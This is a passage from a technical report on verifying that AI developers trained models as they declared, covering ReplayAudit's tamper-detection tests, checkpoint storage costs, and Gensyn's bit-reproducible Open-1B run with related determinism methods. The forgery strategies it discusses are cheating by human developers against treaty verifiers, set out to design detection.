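The agendas agree on a good deal. Scher and Thiergart want a secure place to replay, better protection against forgery, and a separate method for finding undeclared work, and so do Baker and colleagues. The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues also makes a jointly verified data center central to one of its schemes. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three unconnected groups. Scher, Reuel and Bucknall all co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and Baker's. Scher and Thiergart thank Baker and Harack for discussions or comments, and cite Baker's then-unpublished work in several entries, including the one on replay.

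The agendas differ more in how much they expect from replay. Scher and Thiergart prefer methods that do not involve the code when those are good enough, whereas Baker and colleagues make replay a standard part of one of their two off-chip layers and try to supply what it lacks. Baker and colleagues also warn that measurements from outside the chips will always leave some margin of error. They therefore think these layers best suit the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms and more plentiful chips make small amounts of undeclared computing dangerous.

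The lists are least helpful on what would count as success. Scher and Thiergart's entry for replay gives an estimate of one to five years but doesn't specify how large a model the method must handle, how often an honest developer may fail the check, or how many independent attempts at forgery it must survive. Baker and colleagues' summary of open problems calls for tests that detect forged code and data but sets no required detection rate. One team could reasonably call replay ready after repeating a short run on a few chips, while a government might want it to work on a months-long run with a hostile operator. The time estimates would be more useful if they were tied to one of these standards.

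Progress will also depend on how many people work on the problem, and recent signs of that are mixed at best. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out priorities discussed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. Its executive summary identifies three critical areas: preventing and withstanding misuse, making openly released models safer, and evaluating and controlling AI systems that resist oversight. Checking declared training runs isn't among them. In the report's section on "verification", the word means testing whether a system works as specified.

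The contributors hope that the consensus will inform research funding. Baker and colleagues list funding as an unsolved problem, and suggest that government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA (the American military's research agency) could provide it.

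## Training transcripts and ReplayAudit: what a developer must record

Scher and Thiergart rated records among the parts of replay closest to ready, less than a year away. That estimate is plausible if developers only have to keep files, since they already save checkpoints and keep their code and data. But the verifier must also be able to restart the run from any point and have some reason to believe that the files describe the run that took place. These requirements add to what the developer must save and limit how it can train.

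### The fields of a transcript

Choi and colleagues write a transcript as T = {D, M, W}. D is the training data in order. M holds the settings needed to repeat the run: the model's design, the optimizer, the formula for the *loss* (a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are), the random seeds, and if possible the details of the hardware and software. W is the series of checkpoints, ending with the final weights. The developer also hands over the training code.

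These fields come into existence at different times, which limits how early the developer can commit to them.

| Field | Earliest possible commitment | What a later commitment would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Before the first step, if the data exist by then | Searching for innocent data that seem to explain the finished weights |
| Code and settings | Before the first step, with a new entry for each change | Adjusting the account of the run to fit its results |
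| Random seed | After the data are fixed and before the first step | Choosing a convenient starting point |
| Checkpoints | When the developer saves each one | Replacing a checkpoint after learning which segments the verifier will replay |
| Final weights | At the end of the run | Submitting a different model |

### The seed and the code

A random seed is a short number from which a program generates a training run's "random" choices, including the initial weights and the order of the data. A prover that can make these choices freely can cheat by starting from weights that look random but are close to the ones it wants to end with. It can also reorder or alter the data so that each batch pushes the weights in the direction it wants. A replay would succeed in both cases, because the false run is a real calculation that produces the declared result.

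Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a hash function, ∘ joins two strings, and r is an extra 32-bit number. Public programs turn the seed s into the initial weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one example changes the seed and therefore the run, so the prover can't tailor an example to the weights that will exist when the run reaches it.

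In this scheme the prover, not the verifier, picks r, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. It could also try all 4.3 billion values of r in search of one that gives a useful seed. A cautious verifier could supply r itself after receiving the hash of the data.

Choi and colleagues argue informally that searching for a random start that leads to particular weights would be hopeless anyway. Reordering the units in a layer of a neural network doesn't change what the network computes, and 1,000 units have 1,000! possible orders. Each order gives a different list of weights, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them, so the prover would need impractically many attempts to end near one particular list. The argument assumes that these lists lie far apart, which is false for some very simple models.

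The seed rule is useless if the code ignores the seed. A prover could write a program that loads the prescribed initial weights and then overwrites them with values hidden in the data, as in an example from Baker and colleagues. The verifier therefore has to confirm that the code calculates gradients from the declared data, applies the declared optimizer, and does nothing else to the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the code has the structure and data movements of normal training. They also point out that a verifier with a good account of the prover's chip time might be able to assume that a forgery used no more computation than the declared run. That would rule out forgeries that need more computation, but not a trick in the code that needs very little.

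### Testing the records without replaying them

Choi and colleagues found a cheap test that a verifier can run on every segment. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on new text. They measure this *memorization* of an example as

memorization = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on the example)

Average memorization of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment and then faded, both in a small GPT-2 model and in the published Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. A verifier can test 1% of the examples to see whether memorization jumps where the transcript implies it should. This takes about 1.3% of the computation used in training. The effect became clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training.

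The test is good at exposing invented checkpoints. In one simulated forgery, the prover wanted to hide a jump from one model to another, so it filled the gap with weighted averages of the two. It chose the averages so that the loss looked normal throughout, but the expected memorization was missing. The test also detected when the prover had skipped declared data, even if only 5% of a segment.

Undeclared data are harder to detect because the verifier has no copy to test. Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to a segment of web text, and in another experiment added 50% more web text. The memorization test did not detect either addition, but the weights had moved suspiciously far in both cases, and replaying the segment confirmed the problem. A prover could hide the extra movement by skipping as much declared data as it adds, but the memorization test might detect the omission. It could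 also reduce the movement by briefly using a lower learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) than it reports. Choi and colleagues did not test whether this would work without harming the model.

### What ReplayAudit seals

*ReplayAudit*, the scheme for auditing fine-tuning, comes from a team at Shenzhen University and keeps a much finer record. After every step, the provider (the firm that does the fine-tuning) writes a record with ten fields:

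- the version of the record format;
- a fingerprint of the agreed specification, including the original model and the settings;
- the number of the step;
- a hash of the training state before the step;
- a hash of the training state after it;
- the batch's position in the data, with evidence of which batch it was;
- a hash of the previous record's commitment, so that nobody can reorder or remove records;
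- markers for checkpoints and for the last step;
- a hash of the final weights, in the last record only;
- the reported loss, the size of the change to the weights, and the learning rate.

The provider hashes each record together with a random number, which takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. It also saves a full checkpoint every few steps, usually every five in the experiments. When training ends, the provider *seals* the run by giving the auditor a short summary that commits the provider to all the records, the final weights and the rule for choosing which steps to replay.

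In tests on a tiny model, the team left out some of these fields. Without the specification's fingerprint, a provider could swap the original model undetected. Without the batch hash, it could train on other data, and without the checkpoint hash, it could forge a checkpoint in the last block of steps.

The version tested on real language models is simpler than the full design. The auditor draws its own random numbers instead of taking them from a public source, and it checks the hash and position of each batch but gets no proof that the batch belongs to the agreed dataset. The auditor also sees the provider's checkpoints and data, which a rival state could not accept outside a secure facility.

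### Choosing the steps to replay

With ten purely random draws from a 200-step run, an auditor has only a 5% chance of picking the one step that a provider has tampered with. A penalty would then have to be more than 19 times the provider's gain to deter it. *ReplayAudit* tries to improve the odds by drawing more often from steps that look unusual. It scores each step as

score = |d − median of d| / spread of d + |u − median of u| / spread of u

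where d is the change in loss since the previous step and u is the size of the change to the weights. About 80% of the draws come from the 15% of steps with the highest scores, and the rest come from all the remaining steps. For each draw, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, replays up to the chosen step, and compares every state and reported figure along the way.

The team tried this on 200-step runs of a model with 7 billion weights. They tampered with five steps in each run, either by quadrupling the learning rate or by skipping the update, and repeated each experiment three times.

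| Tampering and method of drawing | Tampered steps among the top 15% | Chance that ten draws include a tampered step | Draws needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled, guided draws | 3 of 5 in every run | 64% | 19 |
| Update skipped, guided draws | 0, 1 and 0 of 5 | 5%, 30% and 5% | 92, 33 and 92 |
| Either kind, purely random draws | Not used | 23% | 74 |

Guided drawing therefore helps against one kind of cheating and mostly hurts against the other. The same was true when the team timed complete audits of a smaller model. Guided draws shortened the audit by 49% and 67% for two patterns of learning-rate tampering, but lengthened it by 38% for skipped updates. The team chose the number of draws knowing which steps it had tampered with, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

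The provider also writes the figures that produce the scores. When the team replaced the figures for the tampered steps with smooth ones, guided drawing needed 92 draws, while random drawing needed 74. The false figures would fail a replay, but the auditor would be less likely to choose those steps. A verifier facing a rival state would do better to draw mostly at random, since a prover can't lower the chance that a random draw picks a tampered step by making its records look ordinary.

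### The attacks and the results

The most realistic test was a 100-step fine-tuning run of a model with 7 billion weights. The team decided beforehand to report a false loss at step 19, report a false update size at step 35, and skip the update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps to check. The first seven passed, but step 35 failed because the recorded update size was zero and the replay produced 0.085. The audit stopped there. It had replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds, while the training took 363 seconds. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two deceptions.

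On a model with 1.5 billion weights, all 29 complete audits of an honest run passed and all nine audits of tampered runs failed. This is a good result, but the test was easy because 5% or 10% of the steps in the tampered runs were false.

There is less evidence on other attacks. The team lists seven families, including forged checkpoints and undeclared data, and ran a large simulation of all but one, manipulation of the run's randomness. The results mostly confirm the sampling arithmetic, because the simulation's rules already specify which steps would fail a replay. The simulation also included harmful data that the provider had properly declared, and as expected, the audit never rejected it.

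### From 300 steps of fine-tuning to pretraining

In the result most relevant to large runs, the team replayed 2,100 steps and every bit matched. Of these, 900 came from Qwen2.5-7B, 900 from Llama-3.1-8B and 300 from Qwen2.5-14B, in runs of 300 steps each. The replays used the same type of chip and software as the original runs. They also required deterministic kernels, which caused nearly all of a 13% to 50% slowdown on the 7-billion-weight model.

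*Pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, is a much harder case. The experiment used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight model took only 61 MB. A checkpoint for training all the weights would take about 98 GB at 14 bytes per weight, or 1,600 times as much. The models were also small enough to fit on one chip, so the experiment didn't test training in which thousands of chips add up their gradients over a network.

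The amount of data was small too. With the batches in the team's main setup, 300 steps cover at most 5 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Choi and colleagues trained even a small GPT-2 model on 8.8 billion tokens.

Each replay covers only a short stretch of a pretraining run, so the run's length is less of a worry than rare faults. If 2,100 steps produce no mismatches, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700 (at 95% confidence, if steps fail independently). At that rate, 13% of honest 100-step segments would fail. Long runs also involve broken chips and restarts, sometimes on a different number of machines, and the transcript would have to record each of these changes.

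### Storing the checkpoints

A checkpoint of a model with one trillion weights takes 14 TB at 14 bytes per weight. One common arrangement uses two bytes for the working copy of each weight, four for a more precise copy, and four for each of Adam's two running averages. The table shows the case where the developer keeps one checkpoint per segment and the verifier replays 300 segments.

| Segments in the run | Storage for checkpoints | Share of the run that the verifier repeats |
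|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14,000 TB (14 PB) | 30% |
| 10,000 | 140,000 TB | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1,400,000 TB | 0.3% |

Cutting the replay to a tenth multiplies the storage by ten. The checkpoints in the last row would fill 70,000 hard drives of 20 TB each. If the run took 100 days, the developer would have to save 14 TB every 86 seconds. Developers may not have to keep every checkpoint until the end of the run, though. Shavit assumes they store transcripts only until the verifier inspects them, so monthly inspections would let them delete most of the older checkpoints.

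If replay is exact, the developer can save much more space by keeping many hashes and few full checkpoints. Suppose it hashes the training state at all 100,000 boundaries between segments but keeps only every hundredth checkpoint. The hashes take about 3 MB and the checkpoints 14 PB. When the verifier picks a segment whose starting state is missing, the developer rebuilds that state by replaying training from the last full checkpoint before it. The verifier then hashes the rebuilt state and compares the result with the hash from the original run. If they match, the state is genuine, even though the developer rebuilt it on machines that the verifier doesn't trust.

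The developer has to repeat about 50 segments for each one the verifier picks. For 300 picks that makes 15,000 segments, or 15% of the run (slightly less in practice, because some picks share a checkpoint). After a 100-day run, the same cluster would be busy for about two more weeks. The secure facility would replay only 0.3% of the run. This seems worthwhile, because computers that both sides trust will be much scarcer than the developer's own.

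ReplayAudit depends on exact replay. If the rebuilt state differed from the original even in its last digits, the hashes would not match, and the verifier could not tell an honest rebuild from a forgery. Choi and colleagues suggest a version that tolerates small differences, in which the prover retrains a chosen segment and saves checkpoints at closer intervals for the verifier to test in turn. But the prover would produce these extra checkpoints after learning which segment the verifier had chosen. Hashes recorded during the original run would remove that advantage.

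*ReplayAudit* uses the same idea on a small scale, except that its auditor does the rebuilding. From measured speeds, the team calculated that saving a checkpoint at every step of the 7-billion-weight model would take 4.8% of training time, and that the auditor would replay ten steps to check ten draws. With a checkpoint every 20 steps, saving would take 0.24% of training time, but the auditor would replay about 86 steps. The team chose a checkpoint every five steps, which takes 1% of training time and requires 28 replayed steps. Hashing the state at every step added less than 1% to the training time, but those states were tiny. Nobody has shown how much time hashing would add for a 14 TB state, although each chip could hash its own part.

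### Records for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model may run a web search or a program while it attempts a task, and a grader then scores the attempt. To replay one update, the verifier needs the tasks, the generated text, the tools' outputs, the scores, and the model version that produced the text. Many methods also use the probability the model originally gave each token, so the developer should log those probabilities too.

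The verifier could try to generate the text again, but a tiny numerical difference can change one token, and then everything after it may change. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that switching the software for one part of the model's calculation changed the text for 39% to 55% of prompts. Cankaya's experiments suggest that exact regeneration is possible if the developer records which chips and software it used and how it grouped the prompts. Without all of these records, the verifier has to work from the logged text.

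A developer always has to log the outputs of outside tools, because a web search from last March won't return the same pages today and a verifier can't repeat a conversation with a human tester. Other environments, such as games, are self-contained programs that a verifier can rerun from a recorded seed. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a log that chains together a hash of every event in the environment and every update to the model. With this log, a verifier can confirm that the environment would react the same way again. According to the paper, this does not certify the original training process or the state of the optimizer.

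Logging the text makes replay possible, but it also gives the prover a new way to cheat. The seed rule works because the prover must fix the data before it knows the weights. In reinforcement learning, the prover knows the weights when it produces the data. It could write some text itself, label it as the model's output, and use it to steer the next update, and the replay would still match. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. Their version for data that arrive in large sets, with a new seed for each set, wouldn't show whether the model or the prover wrote the text.

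A verifier could run the logged text through the recorded model to check whether the model would plausibly have written it. This takes less time than generating the text again, because the model can process all the tokens at once. It doesn't help with tool outputs, which the model didn't write. Unless the outside service signs its replies, the verifier has to trust the prover's record of them. The verifier also has to check the scores, so if the grader is another AI model, the developer has to keep that model and its settings.

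Storage is a smaller problem here. Ten trillion generated tokens would take 80 TB, at four bytes for each token and four for its probability. That is less than six checkpoints of the trillion-weight model. Screenshots or copies of a whole computer's files could take far more.

### No shared format

Training transcripts seem to have no common format. The projects described here each designed their own, and *ReplayAudit* changed its format during development to add the loss and update figures. *FSPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, has a different checklist that covers the settings, the log of actions and outcomes, a receipt from the grader, and the code version, including whether there were uncommitted changes. These are sensible things to record, but the checklist is meant to support the study's own reported results rather than to let a suspicious outsider restart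 the training.

Published work often omits even basic information. Verma writes that researchers have settled conventions for reporting datasets, prompts and seeds, but none for the software that runs the model. He cites a 2026 survey of papers whose authors ran language models on their own machines. Among the papers that released no code, only about 36% named the software that ran the model.

Existing standards solve related problems. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing specification lets a developer sign the hashes of a model's files, so that users can check who signed them and whether the files have changed since. SLSA, a standard for software supply chains, covers records of which source files and build system produced a program. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for listing software components, and both can also describe AI models and datasets. A transcript format could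 borrow the signatures and file lists from these standards. But none of them requires developers to record the training state at each segment boundary, so a developer could comply with all of them and still be unable to restart a segment. A signature also proves only who made a claim about the training, not that the claim is true.

Without a common format, a verifier would need a separate replay program for each developer, and both sides would have to check each program for hidden functions.

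## Open-1B: a training run whose every step can be reproduced

*ReplayAudit*'s exact replays covered short fine-tuning runs on single chips. In September 2026 the company Gensyn published a harder test case, a language model it had trained from random weights on 48 chips, using software designed to give the same bits on different kinds of processor. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe the training and say that anyone can now repeat any step of it on ordinary hardware.

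Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens. About 80% of the text was web pages, 12% code, and 8% mathematics and science. The training run used six rented servers with eight Nvidia H100s each. Training took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days, including almost two days lost to failures and other engineering problems.

Gensyn released the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step, which together amount to a complete training transcript. Each hash covers the batches, weights, optimizer state and gradients. Gensyn also released an audit tool that replays a step on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary computer processor or an Apple chip and checks the result against the published hash.

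Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A *deterministic* program produces the same bits every time it runs on the same machine with the same software. A *reproducible* program also produces those bits on other kinds of hardware. Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, but that mode doesn't guarantee the same bits on a different kind of chip.

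### Making different processors round alike

RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, comes from an earlier project on renting computers from strangers. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a scheme in which a client gives the same training job to two providers. If the results differ, a referee compares hashes to find the first step where the two records differ, then the first differing operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The same procedure could help the parties to an agreement by narrowing a dispute over a failed replay to one calculation that both could examine. But it assumes that honest providers always get the same results, and Gensyn wrote RepOps to make sure they do.

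RepOps computes many entries of a matrix product at once, but adds the products within each entry one at a time in a fixed order. The 2025 version handled only 32-bit numbers on a single chip. With it, training a Llama model with one billion weights took 67% longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374% longer on the older T4.

Processors also differ in when they round, so fixing the order is not enough. To calculate a × b + c, some round only the final result, while others round the product and then the sum. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.00880 with one rounding, but 0.01 if the product is first rounded from 5.6088 to 5.61. The programs that translate code into machine instructions make this choice differently for different chips, so RepOps always rounds twice.

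The remaining differences are more obscure. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while other processors keep them by default. RepOps makes every machine replace them with zero, following its general rule of matching the least capable machine. To divide by a whole number, an ordinary processor performs the division, while an Nvidia chip multiplies by the reciprocal, which can change the last bit, so RepOps multiplies on every machine. Each vendor also has its own random-number generator, so RepOps calculates the number at position i directly from the seed and i, however the chip splits up the work.

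### Keeping the data and the sums in order

With ordinary software, changing the number of chips changes which texts share a batch. Gensyn instead defines a single sequence of text windows, W₀, W₁, W₂, …, each long enough for 4,096 predictions. The seed and the list of data files determine the whole sequence, including which source supplies the next document and the shuffled order of documents within each source.

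The program assigns windows to chips only after that. With R chips, chip r gets window m whenever m mod R = r. With 48 chips, chip 5 gets windows 5, 53 and 101, and with 24 chips it would get windows 5, 29 and 53. The whole batch contains the same text in both cases.

After each chip has calculated its gradient, the cluster has to add the gradients together. Standard communication software chooses the order of addition according to the number of chips and the network between them, so a single machine can't repeat it. In Gensyn's version, the eight chips in a server exchange pieces of their gradients, and each chip adds up the eight contributions to its own piece in order of chip number. The six servers then combine their totals in pairs:

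((S₁ + S₂) + (S₃ + S₄)) + (S₅ + S₆)

One computer can add the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. It does the work of each chip in turn, from the first to the 48th, and combines two totals as soon as both are ready, so it never has to hold all six in memory.

### Training with 8-bit integers

Gensyn ran most of the matrix multiplications on 8-bit integers, mainly for speed. The program divides each weight by a *step size*, rounds to one of 256 levels, multiplies and adds the integers, and rescales the answer.

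Integers also suit replay because adding them involves no rounding, so the order doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, and a 32-bit total can reach about 2.1 billion, which leaves room for about 131,000 products. The longest sums in Open-1B's layers when it makes a prediction have 5,632 products. The chip's fast integer circuits can therefore add them in any order. RepOps still has to control the remaining floating-point operations, such as the optimizer's.

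This choice made training unstable during development. In an established version of the method, the model learns the step sizes along with its weights. After about 2,000 training steps, some step sizes had drifted so far that most levels went unused and the gradients in the first part of the model exploded. The usual remedy for unstable low-precision training is to round up or down at random, which breaks exact replay unless the random numbers are reproducible too. Gensyn instead recalculates every step size from the current weights at each training step. This adds about 2% to the training time, whereas giving up 8-bit numbers would have added about 70%.

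Gensyn also trained the same design on the same data with ordinary 16-bit software. The 8-bit model, Open-1B, finished with a loss about 0.2 higher. Judging by how slowly its loss was falling, Open-1B would need four or five times as much data to close that gap. This rough extrapolation suggests that 8-bit training set the run back nearly as much as the slow software did. A developer could avoid the quality loss by using RepOps with 16-bit numbers, but training would be even slower.

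### How good the model is

Open-1B does worse than OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Test | Open-1B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the comparison | 25.4 | 31.9 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 48.6 | 67.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 30.0 | 50.1 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.2 | 26.1 |
| Broad academic knowledge (MMLU) | 25.9 | 26.9 |

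MMLU offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25%, and neither model did much better. OLMo 2 1B was trained on 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Open-1B, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the 8-bit numbers. Donaghy and colleagues blame the shortage of training data, which they attribute to the slow software and limited resources.

### The time a replay takes

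Donaghy and colleagues do not report how long a replay takes or whether anyone outside Gensyn has completed one. Their speed measurements imply that one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step, about a day for the 100 steps between two checkpoints, and about 2.4 years for the whole run.

Gensyn wants auditors to cover every step, because a developer can use only a few training examples to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The run has about 810 segments of 100 steps each, so an auditor who replayed 100 random segments would have only a 12% chance of including a given false step. Gensyn's solution is to have many volunteers each replay a small part of the run. This is reasonable for a public model, but a state could not hand its records to volunteers.

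Auditors also have to trust RepOps, which the paper describes as proprietary. A rival state would want to read the RepOps source code before accepting a match as evidence.

### What exactness cost

Gensyn compared its software with ordinary PyTorch, the most common training software, on the same model and data. The slowdown in the table is relative to PyTorch on the same number of chips.

| Software | Tokens per second, 8 chips | Tokens per second, 48 chips | Slowdown, 8 chips | Slowdown, 48 chips |
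|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 | None | None |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 | 12.2 times | 8.8 times |
| RepOps, 8-bit, no hashing | 42,100 | 217,500 | 6.8 times | 5.2 times |
| RepOps, 8-bit, hashing every step | 40,000 | 169,400 | 7.2 times | 6.7 times |

The paper reports a slowdown of about five times, excluding hashing. The released run hashed every step, so it was nearly seven times slower than PyTorch. At PyTorch's speed, the training would have taken about four days instead of 27.8. The gap is narrower on 48 chips than on eight, partly because the slow network between the servers delayed PyTorch more than the reproducible run. On a better network, the gap on 48 chips might be closer to the gap on eight.

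A typical step took 28 seconds. Hashing took about 6 of those seconds because the program first copied everything from the GPUs to the servers' main processors. Gensyn expects to remove nearly all of this delay by hashing on the GPUs instead. Adding the gradients between servers took another 2.6 seconds. Gensyn's method for this is slow when the number of servers is not a power of two, and this run used six. The method took 254% longer than Nvidia's standard method on six servers, but only 13% longer on two.

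That leaves about 19 seconds, mostly spent on arithmetic. PyTorch finishes a whole step in about 4, so RepOps would still be more than four times slower without the other two delays. The main reason is probably that RepOps can't simply use the fast circuits for floating-point matrix multiplication. It has to control every rounding, and vendors build these circuits to round intermediate results in different ways, as Rhyner, Gao and colleagues explain in *CertiSum* (2026). This part of the slowdown comes from requiring the same answer on every kind of hardware, and repeating a run on the same hardware is much faster.

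### Determinism in ordinary practice

Most people working on exact arithmetic want to find bugs or get the same answer twice, not to verify a treaty. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the text and another calculates the update, and training suffers if the two programs round differently.

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines published an explanation of why language models can give different answers to the same prompt even with random sampling turned off. Willison (2025) quotes its main finding, that the number of requests a server handles at once keeps changing. A server processes several users' prompts as a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers together (the reduction order), so the last digits of one user's result depend on how busy the server is.

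Thinking Machines wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that they produced identical output 1,000 times in a row on a model with 8 billion weights. Rhyner and colleagues report that the kernels take 1.6 to 2.1 times the normal running time. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication alone lost only about 20% of its speed.

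Later that month, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a popular program for running language models. *Detent* (2026) lists a similar mode in vLLM, SGLang's main rival. These modes help with inference, but they guarantee less than "deterministic" may suggest. The definition of batch invariance in *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) assumes that the hardware and software stay the same.

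The best evidence that large developers will accept determinism in training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, with 1.6 trillion weights, about 1,000 times as many as Open-1B. DeepSeek wrote deterministic and batch-invariant kernels for every stage from pretraining to inference, with what it calls "minimal performance overhead". It wanted them for debugging and tracing sudden jumps in the loss.

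DeepSeek's account shows which parts of a large model are difficult to make reproducible. In the attention layers, parallel groups normally add their gradients to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *DASH* (2026) found that gradients from such kernels differ by around 0.0001 between repetitions. DeepSeek gives each group its own total and adds the totals in a fixed order at the end. It also replaced Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication.

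These are the company's own claims, and its section on the kernels gives no figure for the overhead and doesn't cover matching results on another make of chip. According to Rhyner and colleagues, Nvidia reports that on its own hardware, the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, its library for training large models, adds 2% to the running time. The slowdown in *ReplayAudit* was much larger, so the overhead depends on the model and the software.

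### Cheaper ways to match different hardware

It is still unclear whether getting exact results across different hardware has to add as much overhead as it did for Open-1B. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) got identical results from part of a model's calculation on three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for inference, and it describes extending this to other vendors' chips as an open problem.

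CertiSum goes further by making the order of addition irrelevant. It trains with a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, so the products it has to add are whole multiples of a common unit. Call the numbers in that unit aₖ and bₖ. The chip keeps its running total in a 32-bit format with 24 bits of precision. If

|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ| < 2²⁴

and the numbers stay within the format's range, no partial sum can need rounding, whatever the order. The fast circuits of any vendor must then give the same answer. Adding up the products for every entry would be slow, so the program first tries a cheaper upper limit, such as the largest |bₖ| multiplied by the sum of all the |aₖ|. It recalculates the entry exactly if it can't confirm that the fast result is safe. On one collection of educational web pages, 99.2% of the results needed no more than 24 bits.

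Rhyner and colleagues used CertiSum to train a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on both AMD and Nvidia chips. The weights and optimizer states matched bit for bit. With ordinary 4-bit software, the losses on the two vendors' chips differed from the first step, at one point by 20%. CertiSum's exactness made each step take 12% to 60% longer with larger inputs and up to 77% longer with smaller ones. With the larger inputs, training was still at least as fast as ordinary 16-bit training.

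This suggests that much of Open-1B's slowdown is avoidable, although the comparison isn't exact. CertiSum needs recent chips and a developer willing to train in 4-bit numbers. Its speed also depends on the data, and switching from web pages to computer code made each step 16% to 22% slower. Nobody has yet reported using it for a complete training run.

| System | Different number of chips | Different vendor's chips | Reported cost |
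|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core's deterministic mode | No | No | 2% more time |
| Open-1B | One machine can replay 48 chips | Yes | 5 to 7 times as long |
| CertiSum | Yes, tested on up to 4 chips | Yes, tested on AMD and Nvidia | 12% to 77% more time |

For an agreement, the choice depends on which type of chip the verifier will use. If it accepts the type that the prover used, a deterministic mode is enough, and the slowdown may be small enough for developers to accept. If it insists on a different type, the results must match across hardware, and few developers would stretch a three-month run to more than a year to achieve that. Another option, which *Hawkeye* (2026) attempts, is to imitate the original chip's rounding on an ordinary processor, which leaves training at full speed.

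Whichever chips are used, a secure facility will have far fewer of them than the original cluster, but it still has to add numbers in the same order the cluster did. Open-1B's audit tool is built to do this, so Open-1B is valuable even if both sides agree to use Nvidia chips.

### What a small run leaves untested

Open-1B is small enough for each chip to run its own text through the whole model. Developers of larger models also split single matrix multiplications over several chips, which creates more sums for the network to combine. CertiSum handled this kind of splitting on up to four chips, but Open-1B did not need it.

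Many of the largest models, including DeepSeek-V4, are also *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. When different chips send their results to the same place at the same time, the order of arrival can change the sums. DeepSeek solved this by fixing the order of the tokens beforehand and giving each sender separate space for its results. This is good evidence that such a model can be deterministic, but Gensyn has not shown that RepOps could reproduce one on other hardware.

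Open-1B's training partly tested recovery from mid-run failures. Engineering problems split the run into seven parts, and after each interruption Gensyn restarted from a saved checkpoint, repeated some steps, and confirmed that the hashes matched the earlier ones. But the run always resumed on 48 chips. The data loader would deliver the same text to 40 chips, but each chip first adds up its own share of the gradients, so a different number of chips would group the sums differently. Rhyner and colleagues note that Gensyn claims its method works for any number of chips but reports no replay on a different number.

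The communication method would take longer with tens of thousands of chips because it sends the whole gradient in every round of pairing. Each round took roughly 0.6 seconds in Gensyn's tests. With 2,048 servers, the method would need 11 rounds, or about 7 seconds per step on the same network, while the time for Nvidia's standard method barely grows with the number of servers. Faster networks would help, and a better algorithm might too.

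Replay would also become much slower. Suppose 20,000 chips complete a step every 30 seconds. A secure facility with 64 chips of the same type would need at least 2.6 hours to replay one step and 11 days to replay a 100-step segment. A verifier could not replay many segments of that length, so the developer would have to provide starting points much closer together.

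## Cankaya's emulator: recording the order of arithmetic

RepOps makes every chip give the same answer, but it slowed Open-1B's training several times over. In Cankaya's approach, the prover runs its usual fast kernels and records the few facts that determine how its chips rounded. The verifier then reproduces that rounding, either on the same type of chip or with an *emulator*, a program that imitates the chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Cankaya has built an emulator for inference on Nvidia chips. It doesn't cover training, but most of the arithmetic in training is of the same kind.

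### What the prover has to record

Cankaya lists five properties that together fix the result, provided that no kernel adds numbers in order of arrival.

| Property | Why it matters | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | The circuits fix the smallest groups of additions | H100s and H200s matched each other, but A100s and A40s did not |
| Exact weights, in the format used | Compressing the weights rounds them | Two compressed versions of one model gave clearly different results |
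| Division of work among chips | Splitting one sum over several chips creates subtotals | Giving each chip whole layers changed nothing |
| Software versions and custom kernels | A new version may add in a different order | One update of Nvidia's software changed internal values by 1% to 5%, and another changed nothing |
| Batch size | It changes the shapes of the matrices and so the choice of kernel | It often changed the results, but not when the model read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens |

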